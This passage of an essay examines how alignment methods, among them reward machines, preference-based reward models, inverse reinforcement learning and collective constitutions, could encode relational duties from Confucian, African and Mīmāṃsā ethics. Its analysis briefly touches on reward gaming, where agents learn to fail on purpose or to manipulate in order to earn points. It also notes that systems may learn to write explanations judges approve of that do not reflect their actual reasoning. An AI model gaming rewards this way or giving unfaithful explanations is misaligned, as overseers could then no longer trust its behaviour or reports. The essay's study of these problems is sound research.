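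The formula makes an agent care about how much other people have, regardless of who they are. A stranger with 4 units has the same effect on the student's satisfaction as a parent with 4. A designer could give β a separate value for each pair of people and set it higher for parents, which would capture the Confucian habit of starting with those closest. But the relationship would still only change the weight given to goods. A parent who has died receives nothing, so the formula would count three years of mourning only as a loss to the child. It can't represent the years of care that the mourning acknowledges, because it considers only how goods are divided in the present.

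A reward that measures relationships directly could favour driving someone out of a community. In a village of ten people there are 45 pairs, and suppose the reward scores each pair by how well the two get on. One villager has quarrelled with everyone. If the others drive him out, the nine pairs that include him each lose 3 points, while the other 36 pairs, now united against him, each gain 1. The total rises by 9, so a system that maximises harmony would help to drive him out. Metz's later principle, respect for each person's capacity to relate to others, limits what the village may do to him, however much harmony it would gain.

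A penalty for expelling people would not fix this. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the population, so in a large enough village the gains would outweigh any fixed penalty. Metz's principle is closer to a constraint than to a quantity. It also needs an exception for force against people who are attacking others, as in his peacekeeper example. To apply that exception, a system would have to know who started the hostilities.

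### Leaving a ruler, staying with a parent

Confucian remonstrance shows how much a reward needs to include. Education About Asia describes it as the duty of an official or a child to guide a superior, and to criticise them when necessary, whatever the risk. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic on ritual and conduct, covers what to do when the criticism fails. In James Legge's nineteenth-century translation of the chapter *Qu Li II*, on the Chinese Text Project, a minister should not remonstrate with his ruler openly, and if the ruler ignores three remonstrances, the minister should leave his service. A son whose parents ignore three remonstrances "should follow (his remonstrance) with loud crying and tears".

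Legge added the words in brackets. In the Chinese, the son weeps and follows *zhi*, a pronoun that can mean "him", "them" or "it". In Legge's version, the son follows his three appeals with a tearful fourth. The sentence can also mean that he weeps and follows his parents, and so stays with them. This reading better fits the parallel with the minister, where the same pronoun refers to the ruler he leaves. The son doesn't leave in either reading, but a designer would have to choose one before writing any code.

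Other texts suggest why the two cases differ. According to *The Government of the Sages*, a chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, the relation between father and son is part of the nature Heaven gives people. The tie between ruler and minister depends on a shared commitment to what is right. Zhuang (莊), in *屈原「同姓無相去」商榷*, a study of the ancient poet and minister Qu Yuan, quotes a Han-dynasty text that concludes that the minister may leave when that commitment fails.

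Suppose a designer assigns one reward, R(leave), to leaving and another, R(stay), to staying. After three failed remonstrances, the minister's duty requires R(leave) to be greater than R(stay), and the son's requires the opposite. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. More training data would not help, because the reward depends only on the action and not on the role of the person acting. A reward on outcomes avoids the contradiction only if the description of the outcome includes the role, as in something like "a child has abandoned a parent".

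Adding the role alone is not enough, because a minister should remonstrate rather than leave until the ruler has ignored him three times, and after that he should leave instead. The reward for leaving would therefore have to be both lower and higher than the reward for remonstrating. A counter, c, can resolve this by recording how many times the ruler has ignored him, from 0 to 3.

| Role | Ignored remonstrances (c) | Required action | What happens next |
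|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | 0, 1 or 2 | Remonstrate in private | If the ruler ignores it, c rises by 1. If he listens, the case ends. |
| Minister | 3 | Leave the ruler's service | The case ends. |
| Child | 0, 1 or 2 | Remonstrate | If the parents ignore it, c rises by 1. If they listen, the case ends. |
| Child | 3 | Stay with the parents, weeping | c remains at 3. |

This is a small state machine with eight states, one for each combination of role and count. It is in one state at a time and changes state when certain events happen. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) introduced the name "reward machine" for state machines that give rewards to a learning agent.

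If the agent earns 1 point for every correct action, a minister who persuades the ruler at the first attempt earns 1 point, while a minister who fails three times and then leaves earns 4. An agent trained to maximise the total would learn to remonstrate badly. The designer could instead give nothing for correct actions and deduct a point for each wrong one. A minister who did his duty would then score 0 whether or not he persuaded the ruler, so the agent would have no incentive to succeed. A bonus for changing the ruler's mind would create one, but it would also reward manipulating him.

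The machine leaves out much of what a Confucian would care about. Three token objections in one afternoon would be enough to reach the required count, as would three complaints about unrelated matters. In another chapter of the *Book of Rites*, the *Nei Ze*, a son whose father rejects his advice waits until his father seems pleased before trying again, so timing matters as well as number.

The sources also disagree about how to remonstrate. In Sacred-Texts' *Li Ki*, an online copy of Legge's translation of the *Book of Rites*, one passage has the minister remonstrate openly and strongly, which contradicts the rule in *Qu Li*. The same passage has the son conceal his father's faults, while a pupil neither openly reproves a teacher nor conceals the teacher's faults. A designer could easily add a row for the pupil, but would have to decide which passage prevails, or find out what distinguishes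 the cases, before entering "openly" or "in private" for the minister.

"Stay" could also mislead a programmer who took it to mean "obey". In the Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, another chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether obeying a father's orders counts as filial piety. Confucius indignantly replies that a son must remonstrate when his father is about to do wrong. In the Chinese Text Project's *Way of the Son*, Xunzi says a filial son disobeys when obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or require him to behave like a beast. A son can therefore stay with his parents and still refuse to help them do wrong. The machine would need another variable for whether he takes part, and someone would have to judge when one of Xunzi's conditions holds.

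### What comparisons of answers can represent

Designers rarely write rewards like these by hand for a language model. They usually ask judges to compare answers and train a reward model on the results. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, a paper about companion chatbots, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) assert that "preference optimization cannot represent relational ethics at all". They argue that relational obligations are not preferences, because a preference is something a user would choose if asked, while an obligation can arise from how a company designs a system, even if no one chose it. They add that judges who compare single answers cannot see an attachment that builds over months.

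The history of the companion chatbot Replika supports part of this. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company behind Replika removed the chatbot's romantic features without warning users. Many grieved as if they had lost a partner. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School study in which the share of posts about mental health on a Replika forum rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent after the change. Ranking the chatbot's answers could not have prevented this harm, because the company caused it, and any duty to warn users was the company's.

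The remonstrance machine shows, though, that "at all" is too strong as a claim about what comparisons can represent. Suppose the designers show judges the role and the count, and ask which action the duty requires. For a minister with three failures, the judges choose leaving. If the reward model learns to score leaving 3 points above staying, it predicts that judges will choose leaving with probability 1 / (1 + e^−3), or about 95 per cent. For a child it learns the reverse. Although the method is called preference optimisation, the judges have reported what they think someone ought to do, which may not be what they would like.

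Now suppose the role is hidden from both the judges and the reward model, and half the cases involve ministers and half involve children. Even if the judges guessed right every time, their choices would split evenly between leaving and staying. The best-fitting scores would then be equal, and the model would predict 50 per cent for both. The same method succeeds in the first case and fails in the second because only the first comparison includes the role.

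Judges can also compare sequences of behaviour instead of single answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. In principle, a designer could give every complete history of a relationship its own score. Such a reward could represent any duty that depends on what has happened between two people, but the number of histories quickly becomes unmanageable. If each exchange can go in ten ways, twenty exchanges can produce 10^20 histories.

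The approach is practical when a short summary contains everything that matters, as the count of ignored remonstrances does for the rule in *Qu Li*. Nobody knows what summary would capture the trust between two people who have relied on each other for years. Pasandi and Pasandi are therefore right that a system trained only on single answers can miss a growing dependence, even if judges approve of every message. They accept that existing alignment methods are useful for governing individual answers and present their framework as a complement.

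A reward can also produce the right behaviour without representing the reasons for it. Two advisers might both tell the child to stay, one because she believes that nobody can end the tie between parent and child, and the other because he wants to protect the child's inheritance. If all the parents in the training cases are rich, the two advisers will give the same advice and earn the same rewards, but their advice will differ when a child of poor parents asks.

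Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering records that someone ranks A above B but not why, and that utility functions cannot represent justifications "without impractically large state spaces". Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that preference data look the same whether a person chose an answer out of deep commitment, whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding.

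Designers can reduce the gap by having judges compare explanations as well as actions. A judge could then mark down the adviser who mentions the inheritance. However, this teaches a system to write explanations that judges approve of, which may not describe how it reached its decision. Pasandi and Pasandi's claim would be more defensible if it said that comparisons cannot capture a duty that depends on facts missing from them, and that a system can rank actions correctly for the wrong reasons.

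### Constraints and the logic of obligation

A hard constraint removes an action from the agent's options, whatever reward the action would bring. Such constraints suit duties like not expelling an innocent villager, which no amount of benefit to others is supposed to outweigh. They don't determine which of the permitted actions is best, or what to do when every available action breaks some constraint.

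Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, addresses both with a simulated robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People may be on the bridge, where the robot could knock them off, or drowning in the river. The robot derives its obligations from morally relevant facts using default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. It ought to rescue anyone in the water and ought not to push anyone on the bridge. When it cannot reach a drowning person without pushing someone, a ranking of the rules determines which obligation prevails.

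Dargasz separates avoiding harm from giving help. A technique called shielding can enforce the ban on pushing by blocking any move that would break it. Blocking moves will not get anybody out of the river, so the robot also has to learn to do that. Because the robot derives its obligations from explicit facts and rules, an observer can see why it acted as it did, which is impossible with a single reward score.

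The robot learns its rules from corrections. If it passes a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the missing rule. Dargasz suggests that a group of stakeholders could act as judge, but in the prototype the judge was a program that followed rules of its own. The promising first results therefore show that an agent can learn rules from a consistent teacher. Confucians who disagree about when a son may hide his father's theft would give inconsistent corrections, and the designer would have to decide whose to use.

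Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, makes it possible to check such rules for contradictions. Scholars of Mīmāṃsā, the Indian school devoted to interpreting the ritual commands of the Vedas, have worked on similar problems for more than two thousand years. Agata Ciabattoni, Elisa Freschi and colleagues (2015), in *Mīmāṃsā Deontic Logic*, took principles of interpretation from the school's texts and turned them into axioms. They write O(A/B) for "A is obligatory given B". Put in plain words, the axioms for obligation are:

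1. If doing A necessarily involves doing B, then wherever A is obligatory, B is obligatory too.
2. If A and B necessarily exclude each other, they cannot both be obligatory under the same condition.
3. If two conditions are necessarily equivalent, they give rise to the same obligations.

They tested the logic on an old puzzle, an apparent contradiction in the Vedas. The Vedas forbid harm to any living being, but they also prescribe the Śyena, a sacrifice that kills an enemy, for someone who wishes to harm one.

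To see whether they do, we can assume that the general ban on harm also applies to a man who wishes to harm his enemy. Given his wish, the Śyena is obligatory. The Śyena necessarily involves harm, so by the first axiom harm is obligatory for him as well. By the assumption, refraining from harm is also obligatory for him. Because harming and refraining exclude each other, the second axiom does not allow both to be obligatory under the same condition, so the assumption leads to a contradiction.

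However, none of the axioms supports the assumption. In this logic, a duty that holds in general does not automatically hold under every more specific condition. Without the assumption, the two commands do not contradict each other. Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues found that this result agrees with the solution of Prabhākara, an early Mīmāṃsā philosopher.

Consistency does not settle what the man should do. *Mīmāṃsā Deontic Reasoning Using Specificity* (Lellmann, Gulisano and Ciabattoni, 2021) formalises another of the school's principles, that a more specific command prevails over a more general one. Applied mechanically here, the principle would favour the killing, which Mīmāṃsā authors did not want anyone to carry out. A designer would also have to encode the Mīmāṃsā view that a prohibition binds more strongly than an optional rite performed to get something one wants. The logic does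 not supply these rankings, but a designer can use it to find where one is missing.

The same notation can express the remonstrance rule: O(leave / minister and three ignored) and O(stay / child and three ignored). These formulas show a gap in the rule, because neither exactly fits a minister who is the ruler's kinsman but not his child. Qu Yuan was in this position, as a minister of the state of Chu who came from its ruling clan. After slander cost him the king's trust, he thought about leaving but stayed. According to Zhuang, commentators from Wang Yi to Zhu Xi explained his decision by a more specific rule of ritual, that a minister who shares the ruler's surname does not leave.

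A programmer could add this rule in one line, and the system would give Qu Yuan's answer. Zhuang objects that the rule alone does not explain Qu Yuan's decision. Qu Yuan's poems move between anger, doubt and attachment, and Zhuang thinks an explanation has to consider what he felt as well as what he took to be right. The rule leaves out this struggle, which a Confucian teacher might consider the part most worth learning from.

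Deontic logic also requires someone to have put the duties into sentences. Mīmāṃsā suits it unusually well because the school starts with a fixed body of commands and works out how they fit together. Someone looking for an episode of the *Mahābhārata* that resembles their own dilemma has no such list. Success in formalizing ritual commands is therefore weak evidence that a designer could formalize the rest of dharma in the same way.

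### Richer structures and continuing processes

Spizzirri argues that any target fixed in advance, as in the approaches so far, will eventually fail as systems become more capable and autonomous. Like Gabriel, he holds that what people choose does not settle what they ought to choose. He also argues that values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale, and that a widely used system changes the world its target described. For example, designers may define consent as a user's explicit agreement and require an assistant to obtain it. If users later come to trust the assistant as a friend, they may agree to things they would otherwise have refused, and it becomes unclear whether they have really consented.

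Spizzirri attributes the problem to closure, the moment when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. He considers fixed specifications often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. He also acknowledges that he hasn't shown every possible fixed target must fail, only that the known remedies undermine one another. The remonstrance machine fits this account because it would be adequate in a program that answers questions about the *Book of Rites*, but has no entry for an employee whose manager ignores three warnings about fraud.

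Edelman and colleagues propose a different form of value target, "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. They criticise both preference-based models and "values-as-text", the practice of giving a language model written principles and trusting it to interpret them. Thick models should distinguish values from fads and addictions, represent shared norms and roles, and apply the justification for a value to situations nobody foresaw. Edelman and colleagues compare the structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says.

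One of their examples is a model that describes a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. A thick account of filial piety might list what a good son notices, such as whether his parents are losing face or are in a mood to listen. It could connect these to the care he received as a child and to the aim of keeping his parents from doing wrong. With this information, a system could work out that three hurried objections do not amount to remonstrance, which the counter could not do. The system might also respond sensibly to the stepchild or the employee.

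The proposal needs a way to decide what belongs in such a description. Edelman and colleagues want models to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love, responsibility and community. This test works poorly for a minority tradition, because outsiders might see a practice such as three years of mourning as a custom that a few people happen to like rather than as a value. It works even worse for dissenters within the tradition.

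Thick models are also harder to test than the remonstrance machine. Anyone can give the machine the case of a minister whom the ruler has ignored three times and check whether it answers "leave". Two teams of scholars could write different thick accounts of filial piety, both with roles, reasons and shared norms, and *Full-Stack Alignment* gives no procedure for finding out which one competent Confucians would accept. The paper says that people already use thick models in alignment research, but its comparison of approaches describes them as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. An early research programme can reasonably lack finished tests, but until it has them, a developer cannot use a thick model to show that a system is faithful.

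Civic AI puts more weight on process. It comes from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where Audrey Tang, known for work on digital democracy in Taiwan, and Caroline Green are among those developing it. The programme draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out six principles:

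- **Attentiveness** means noticing the needs and circumstances of different people.
- **Responsibility** means staying engaged and accountable as relationships change.
- **Competence** means acting in ways that are feasible and work in context.
- **Responsiveness** means changing course when a community objects.
- **Solidarity** means supporting respect, communication and shared flourishing, and turning conflict into cooperation.
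- **Symbiosis** means building AI as a shared good that communities create for themselves, with a sense of having enough.

In this approach, the system is supposed to maintain the relationship and keep adjusting to the people it serves. To illustrate responsiveness, the Institute compares the system to a *kami*, a spirit that in Shinto belief watches over a particular piece of land. In the student's case, such a system would focus less on finding the correct verdict and more on whether the family was still talking and whether anyone had stopped listening. The approach can account for shared history and disagreement, which the simpler formulas leave out.

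The principles do not define what counts as failure, so a system that questions the student closely and one that tactfully leaves the family alone could both be called attentive. The Institute itself describes Civic AI as an invitation, not a finished framework, and as a complement to existing methods. Care ethics is also a particular moral outlook. Civic AI's emphasis on democratic participation would suit Metz's account of African harmony better than a Confucian household in which children defer to their parents.

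A designer could try to measure responsiveness by how often an objection changes the system's behaviour. But a system that gave in to every objection would get a perfect score, even if some objectors wanted it to ignore their neighbours. A useful measure would have to separate objections that deserve a change from those that don't, which again requires a moral standard.

Designers could publish a dated version of the duties they intend a system to follow, along with cases and the answers they expect. They could then test the system against that version and revise the duties when adherents show that they are wrong. This would answer Spizzirri's objection to closed specifications and give critics something definite to check. Designers would still have to say whose objections can change the next version.

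## Learning a tradition from the people who hold it

Designers can try to infer a tradition's duties from its adherents instead of writing them out themselves. They can watch how adherents behave, ask them to compare answers, or have them agree on principles. Behaviour is the least direct evidence, because people do not always fulfil these duties.

### What people do

Children pick up much of a community's morality by watching and joining in, before anyone explains it. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to train machines in a similar way. The designer supplies examples of behaviour instead of writing a reward, and an algorithm searches for a reward that would explain them. An agent that has learned the reward may also choose suitable actions in situations the examples did not cover.

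Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this at the University of Washington. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player worked on one side of a kitchen and scored points by delivering onion soup. The participant's onions were close to the stove. The other cook, which was secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for its onions. Participants could leave an onion on a bridge for the other cook, but this took time, so they scored fewer points. The program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

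Earlier research had led the team to expect more sharing from Latino participants. In the first round they shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, against 0.14 for White participants. Participants then swapped sides for a round, and the program helped half of them. Those who had received help shared more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round, and the team used that round to train its agents:

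1. The researchers described each moment of play with 18 numbers, which recorded such things as the player's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge.
2. A neural network, which began with arbitrary weights, turned these numbers into a reward.
3. An agent learned to play for that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. The algorithm compared how often the agent and the human players reached each situation.
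5. It raised the reward for situations that people reached more often than the agent did, and lowered it for those they reached less often.
6. It repeated steps 3 to 5 to bring the agent's play closer to theirs.

Suppose people left an onion on the bridge in 16 of every 100 deliveries and the agent did so in 5. The difference, 0.11, is positive, so the algorithm would raise the reward for leaving one there and retrain the agent.

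The agent trained on Latino participants' play valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White participants' play. This held in six new kitchen layouts without further training. The researchers then tested the agents on a different problem, in which each repeatedly chose whether to keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. They carried over the values from the kitchen, deciding by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource". Both agents valued having the resource themselves at 1. The agent trained on Latino data valued the other agent having it at 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the agent trained on White data, and it donated more often.

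Those numbers make the result unsurprising. No people played the donation game, so the test shows that designers can transfer a learned reward to a new problem, but not that Latino and White people would behave differently there. Oliveira and colleagues suggest checking this in future research. Gender also complicates the comparison between the groups. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour too. Besides, "White" and "Latino" are broad ethnic categories, not moral traditions, and a participant might have shared because of Catholic teaching on charity, a grandmother's example or boredom with the task.

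Even a cleaner experiment would leave the reward underdetermined, meaning that several rewards would explain the same behaviour. Researchers often model imperfect choice with the same formula that reward models use, but divide the difference in reward by a number T. The probability of sharing is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(R_share − R_cook)/T))

where R_share and R_cook are the rewards for the two actions and T measures how carelessly the player chooses. If a player shares one onion in five, then (R_cook − R_share)/T must be about 1.39. With T at 1, the player values cooking 1.39 points more than sharing. With T at 2, the difference is 2.77 points. Adding 5 points to both rewards would not change the player's behaviour at all. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who developed early algorithms for the method, pointed out an extreme case: a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour,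 because no action is then better than another.

Motives are difficult to separate for a similar reason. A participant who shared may have cared about the other cook or just wanted the calls for help to stop. The program called every time it passed the bridge empty-handed, so the recordings contain little evidence to distinguish the two motives. More varied situations would help, but they can also show that there was no single value to find. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

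The larger problem in encoding a tradition is that its adherents often fall short of it. Zai Wo thought one year was long enough to mourn a parent. An algorithm that learned from a town of people like him would treat one year as right and Confucius as an outlier. It would also miss what adherents do out of sight. Confucian remonstrance is usually private, so an observer who saw a family only in public might conclude that sons never object.

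An algorithm can learn a group's prejudices along with its generosity. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering what an agent learns and does, but designers would need a standard for the filter that does not come from the group's behaviour. Apologies and reproaches would be better evidence than most actions, since they show which conduct people think is wrong. But using them means interpreting what people say, and it may then be simpler to ask people for their judgements.

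### How a reward model pools judgements

People who compare answers can endorse conduct they rarely achieve themselves. But the usual method combines their comparisons into a single score, which can hide serious disagreement.

Suppose answer X advises the student to stay on the unwanted degree course, and answer Y supports leaving. Developers recruit 100 judges from the student's community. Seventy are of the parents' generation and prefer X 80 per cent of the time. The other 30 are the student's age and prefer X 10 per cent of the time. If each judge makes one comparison, X gets 56 votes from the older judges and 3 from the younger ones, or 59 per cent overall. A reward model that does not know who the judges are will match this rate by scoring X above Y by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. It would learn the same gap if all 100 judges were nearly undecided and each preferred X 59 per cent of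 the time, so the gap does not show that the two generations disagree.

Further training can turn this modest lead into a model that almost always answers X. When developers train the language model on these scores, they normally penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds of giving X rather than Y by e^(0.36/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.1, it will end up giving X about 97 per cent of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, calls such concentration on a few high-scoring answers "preference collapse".

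Some disagreement among judges is error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts labelled for hate speech, suggests that training on majority labels makes a model overconfident where the labellers disagreed, but it also notes that a two-to-one split could mean that one labeller misread the post. Misreading is a much less plausible explanation when 30 people of the same generation reject an answer nine times in ten.

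One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group. Group A's would favour X by 1.39 and group B's would favour Y by 2.20, so the disagreement would remain visible. The developers would still have to decide how the language model should handle it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a "max-min" approach, which improves the result for the group that does worst. If the model must always give the same answer, this approach selects Y, because Y suits group A 20 per cent of the time while X suits group B only 10 per cent of the time. The preference of the 30 judges in group B then overrides that of the 70 in group A. If the model can vary its answer, the approach gives X and Y equally often, which suits each group 50 per cent of the time, but a student who asked twice could then get opposite advice.

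The approach also requires stable, coherent groups, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* warns that real people may not fit into them. The views of the few young judges who think the student should stay would be lost in group B. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a reward model for each judge, as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, and then drawing a jury from these models. This keeps individual differences, but the answer depends on which models are drawn. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method can take account of diverse views and still select one acceptable answer and discard the others.

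### Judges from another country or class

If everyone's preferences stay the same, X wins the pooled vote only if group A makes up more than about 57 per cent of the judges. With 50 judges from each group, X gets 45 per cent and the model learns to support leaving. A government or company could exploit this by choosing judges for their views, but ordinary hiring decisions can unintentionally have the same effect.

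Companies often hire judges where labour is cheap. *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, a 2026 position paper by Zhang and Lu, says that firms routinely outsource this work to countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and cites a 2023 report in *Time* that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour. A contractor in Nairobi who compares answers for a Confucian assistant may know little about Confucian ethics, and could rely on personal moral views, a popular idea of what Confucians think, or the client's instructions.

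In the Russian magazine Profile, a researcher named Didenko claims that the personal views of the people who compare a model's answers prevail. He says that "American" models in fact reflect Indian values, because Indian workers compare the answers and India places more weight on the collective. He makes a similar point about class in Russia, where he says companies align GigaChat and YandexGPT inside the country, so the models tend to reflect employees of technology firms, who are readier than the average Russian to argue with a boss.

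Didenko's explanation of American models is hard to reconcile with Jeripity Venkata's finding that commercial models lean towards individualist advice. Varshney's account of the industry suggests why. If judges must apply the client's values or lose their pay, they will try to predict the client's preferred answer, and their own values may have little influence. The model then reflects the values of the people who wrote the instructions. High agreement among the judges would be poor evidence of a shared moral view, since it might only show that the instructions were clear.

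Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on how much the instructions leave open. *Hidden Consensus* cites research in which the judges' demographics and how researchers handled disagreement changed the trained model's behaviour. Developers who want a model to imitate a tradition should therefore record who the judges are and what question they answered, because the same person can choose differently when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer would a competent Confucian accept?"

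### Asking people to agree on principles

Developers can ask a community what principles it wants a model to follow, instead of inferring its values from thousands of comparisons. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, a collaboration between Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. In it, 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not meet, leaving 275 statements.

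Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. They ranked the statements by this score rather than by total votes, and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72. They then reworded the statements as instructions and trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's.

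The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

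Multiplying the shares prevents a large group from outvoting a smaller one. If the two generations judging the student's case were the opinion groups, and preferring an answer counted as agreeing with it, X would score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and Y would score 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Neither would get into the constitution, so the model would have no rule for the question that divides the community and would fall back on its earlier training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The criticism is fair where a minority is too small or scattered to form an opinion group. If a tenth of each group rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass easily.

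Requiring broad agreement also favours vague statements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, single out as an example the principle that a model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, is to ask people about particular situations. They tried it with 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, or a parent asking what to do about a son who won't do his homework.

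A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. When someone offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good it protected, or what the person had attended to when making a similar choice. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. GPT-4 also wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. Where most participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for web pages. A value ranks higher when the values it improves on are themselves highly ranked.

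About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. One value, "Informed Autonomy", was the most common among participants who told the chatbot that they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the process can favour the values of people with relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. The evidence is thin because it comes from one value on one question. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers admit they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. They left training a model on the graph to later work.

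The interview is a particular problem for moral traditions because it can change what a participant believes. In one of the paper's examples, the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" appears beside a values card about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and experience. An adherent may believe that a religious leader's ruling is binding, which is a much stronger claim than that older people give useful advice. A method that treats rules as a way to reach a deeper value suits traditions that see rules that way, but it could make other traditions look more alike, and more liberal, than they are.

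OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited more widely, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 sensitive requests and ranked four possible answers to each. The company had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that participants agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

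Agreement in some countries could be much lower than the 80 per cent average. OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) favours "public constitutional AI", in which a political community adopts a model's rules in public, publishes its reasons and can later amend the rules.

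Projects outside the United States have partly done this. *Apertus* (2025) presents a Swiss language model whose developers wrote a charter drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism, then surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with it. The developers plan to open the charter to wider participation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* claims that governments "from India to the UK to Taiwan" have used its work, but this is the organisation's own account and does not show that any of those governments trained a model on what the public told them.

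The most detailed recent proposal, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), is set in Denmark. It proposes that citizens keep revising the constitution of a national model, and that the text mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is contested if a disagreement about values survives informed discussion and belongs to a constituency, so a lone dissenter is not enough. The constitution then prints the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until someone applies it to a case. Under this scheme, the generations' dispute over the student would appear in the constitution, whereas the formula in *Collective Constitutional AI* would drop it.

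Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a simulation. The constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberating body. A real body may not have that proportion. National constitutions are also a poor fit for traditions, which often don't follow national borders. A Danish process would include Danes of every religion and none, while Confucians live in China, Korea, Vietnam and many other places, and no single state can speak for them.

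### Whose judgement counts

Counting all 100 judges equally favours telling the student to stay. Giving most weight to people in the student's position favours leaving. Confucian scholars might support either answer, or reject both and say the student should keep trying to persuade the parents.

The argument for giving everyone an equal vote is that no one has a natural right to decide for others. Huang and colleagues describe their process as one attempt at a fair procedure, because every participant could express a view and vote on equal terms. Beltoft and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. An equal vote is also easy to understand and check. But it requires a list of voters, and who belongs to a tradition can be part of the dispute, as with Ambedkar's relation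 to Hinduism after he became a Buddhist. Klingefjord and colleagues add that voting pulls the result towards average opinion and makes poor use of expertise.

One argument for relying on recognised scholars is that the traditions themselves rarely treat all opinions as equal. Confucius and Menkiti, for instance, both thought that good judgement takes many years to develop. Few adherents have studied how Mīmāṃsā scholars resolve conflicts between Vedic commands, so polling a random sample would mostly collect guesses. But someone has to decide which scholars to recognise, and established institutions have often kept women and people of low caste from becoming scholars. The moral graph avoids naming experts, but it favours personal experience, which is different from knowledge of a tradition. A woman who has considered an abortion may understand the decision better than a theologian does, without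 knowing more about what her church teaches.

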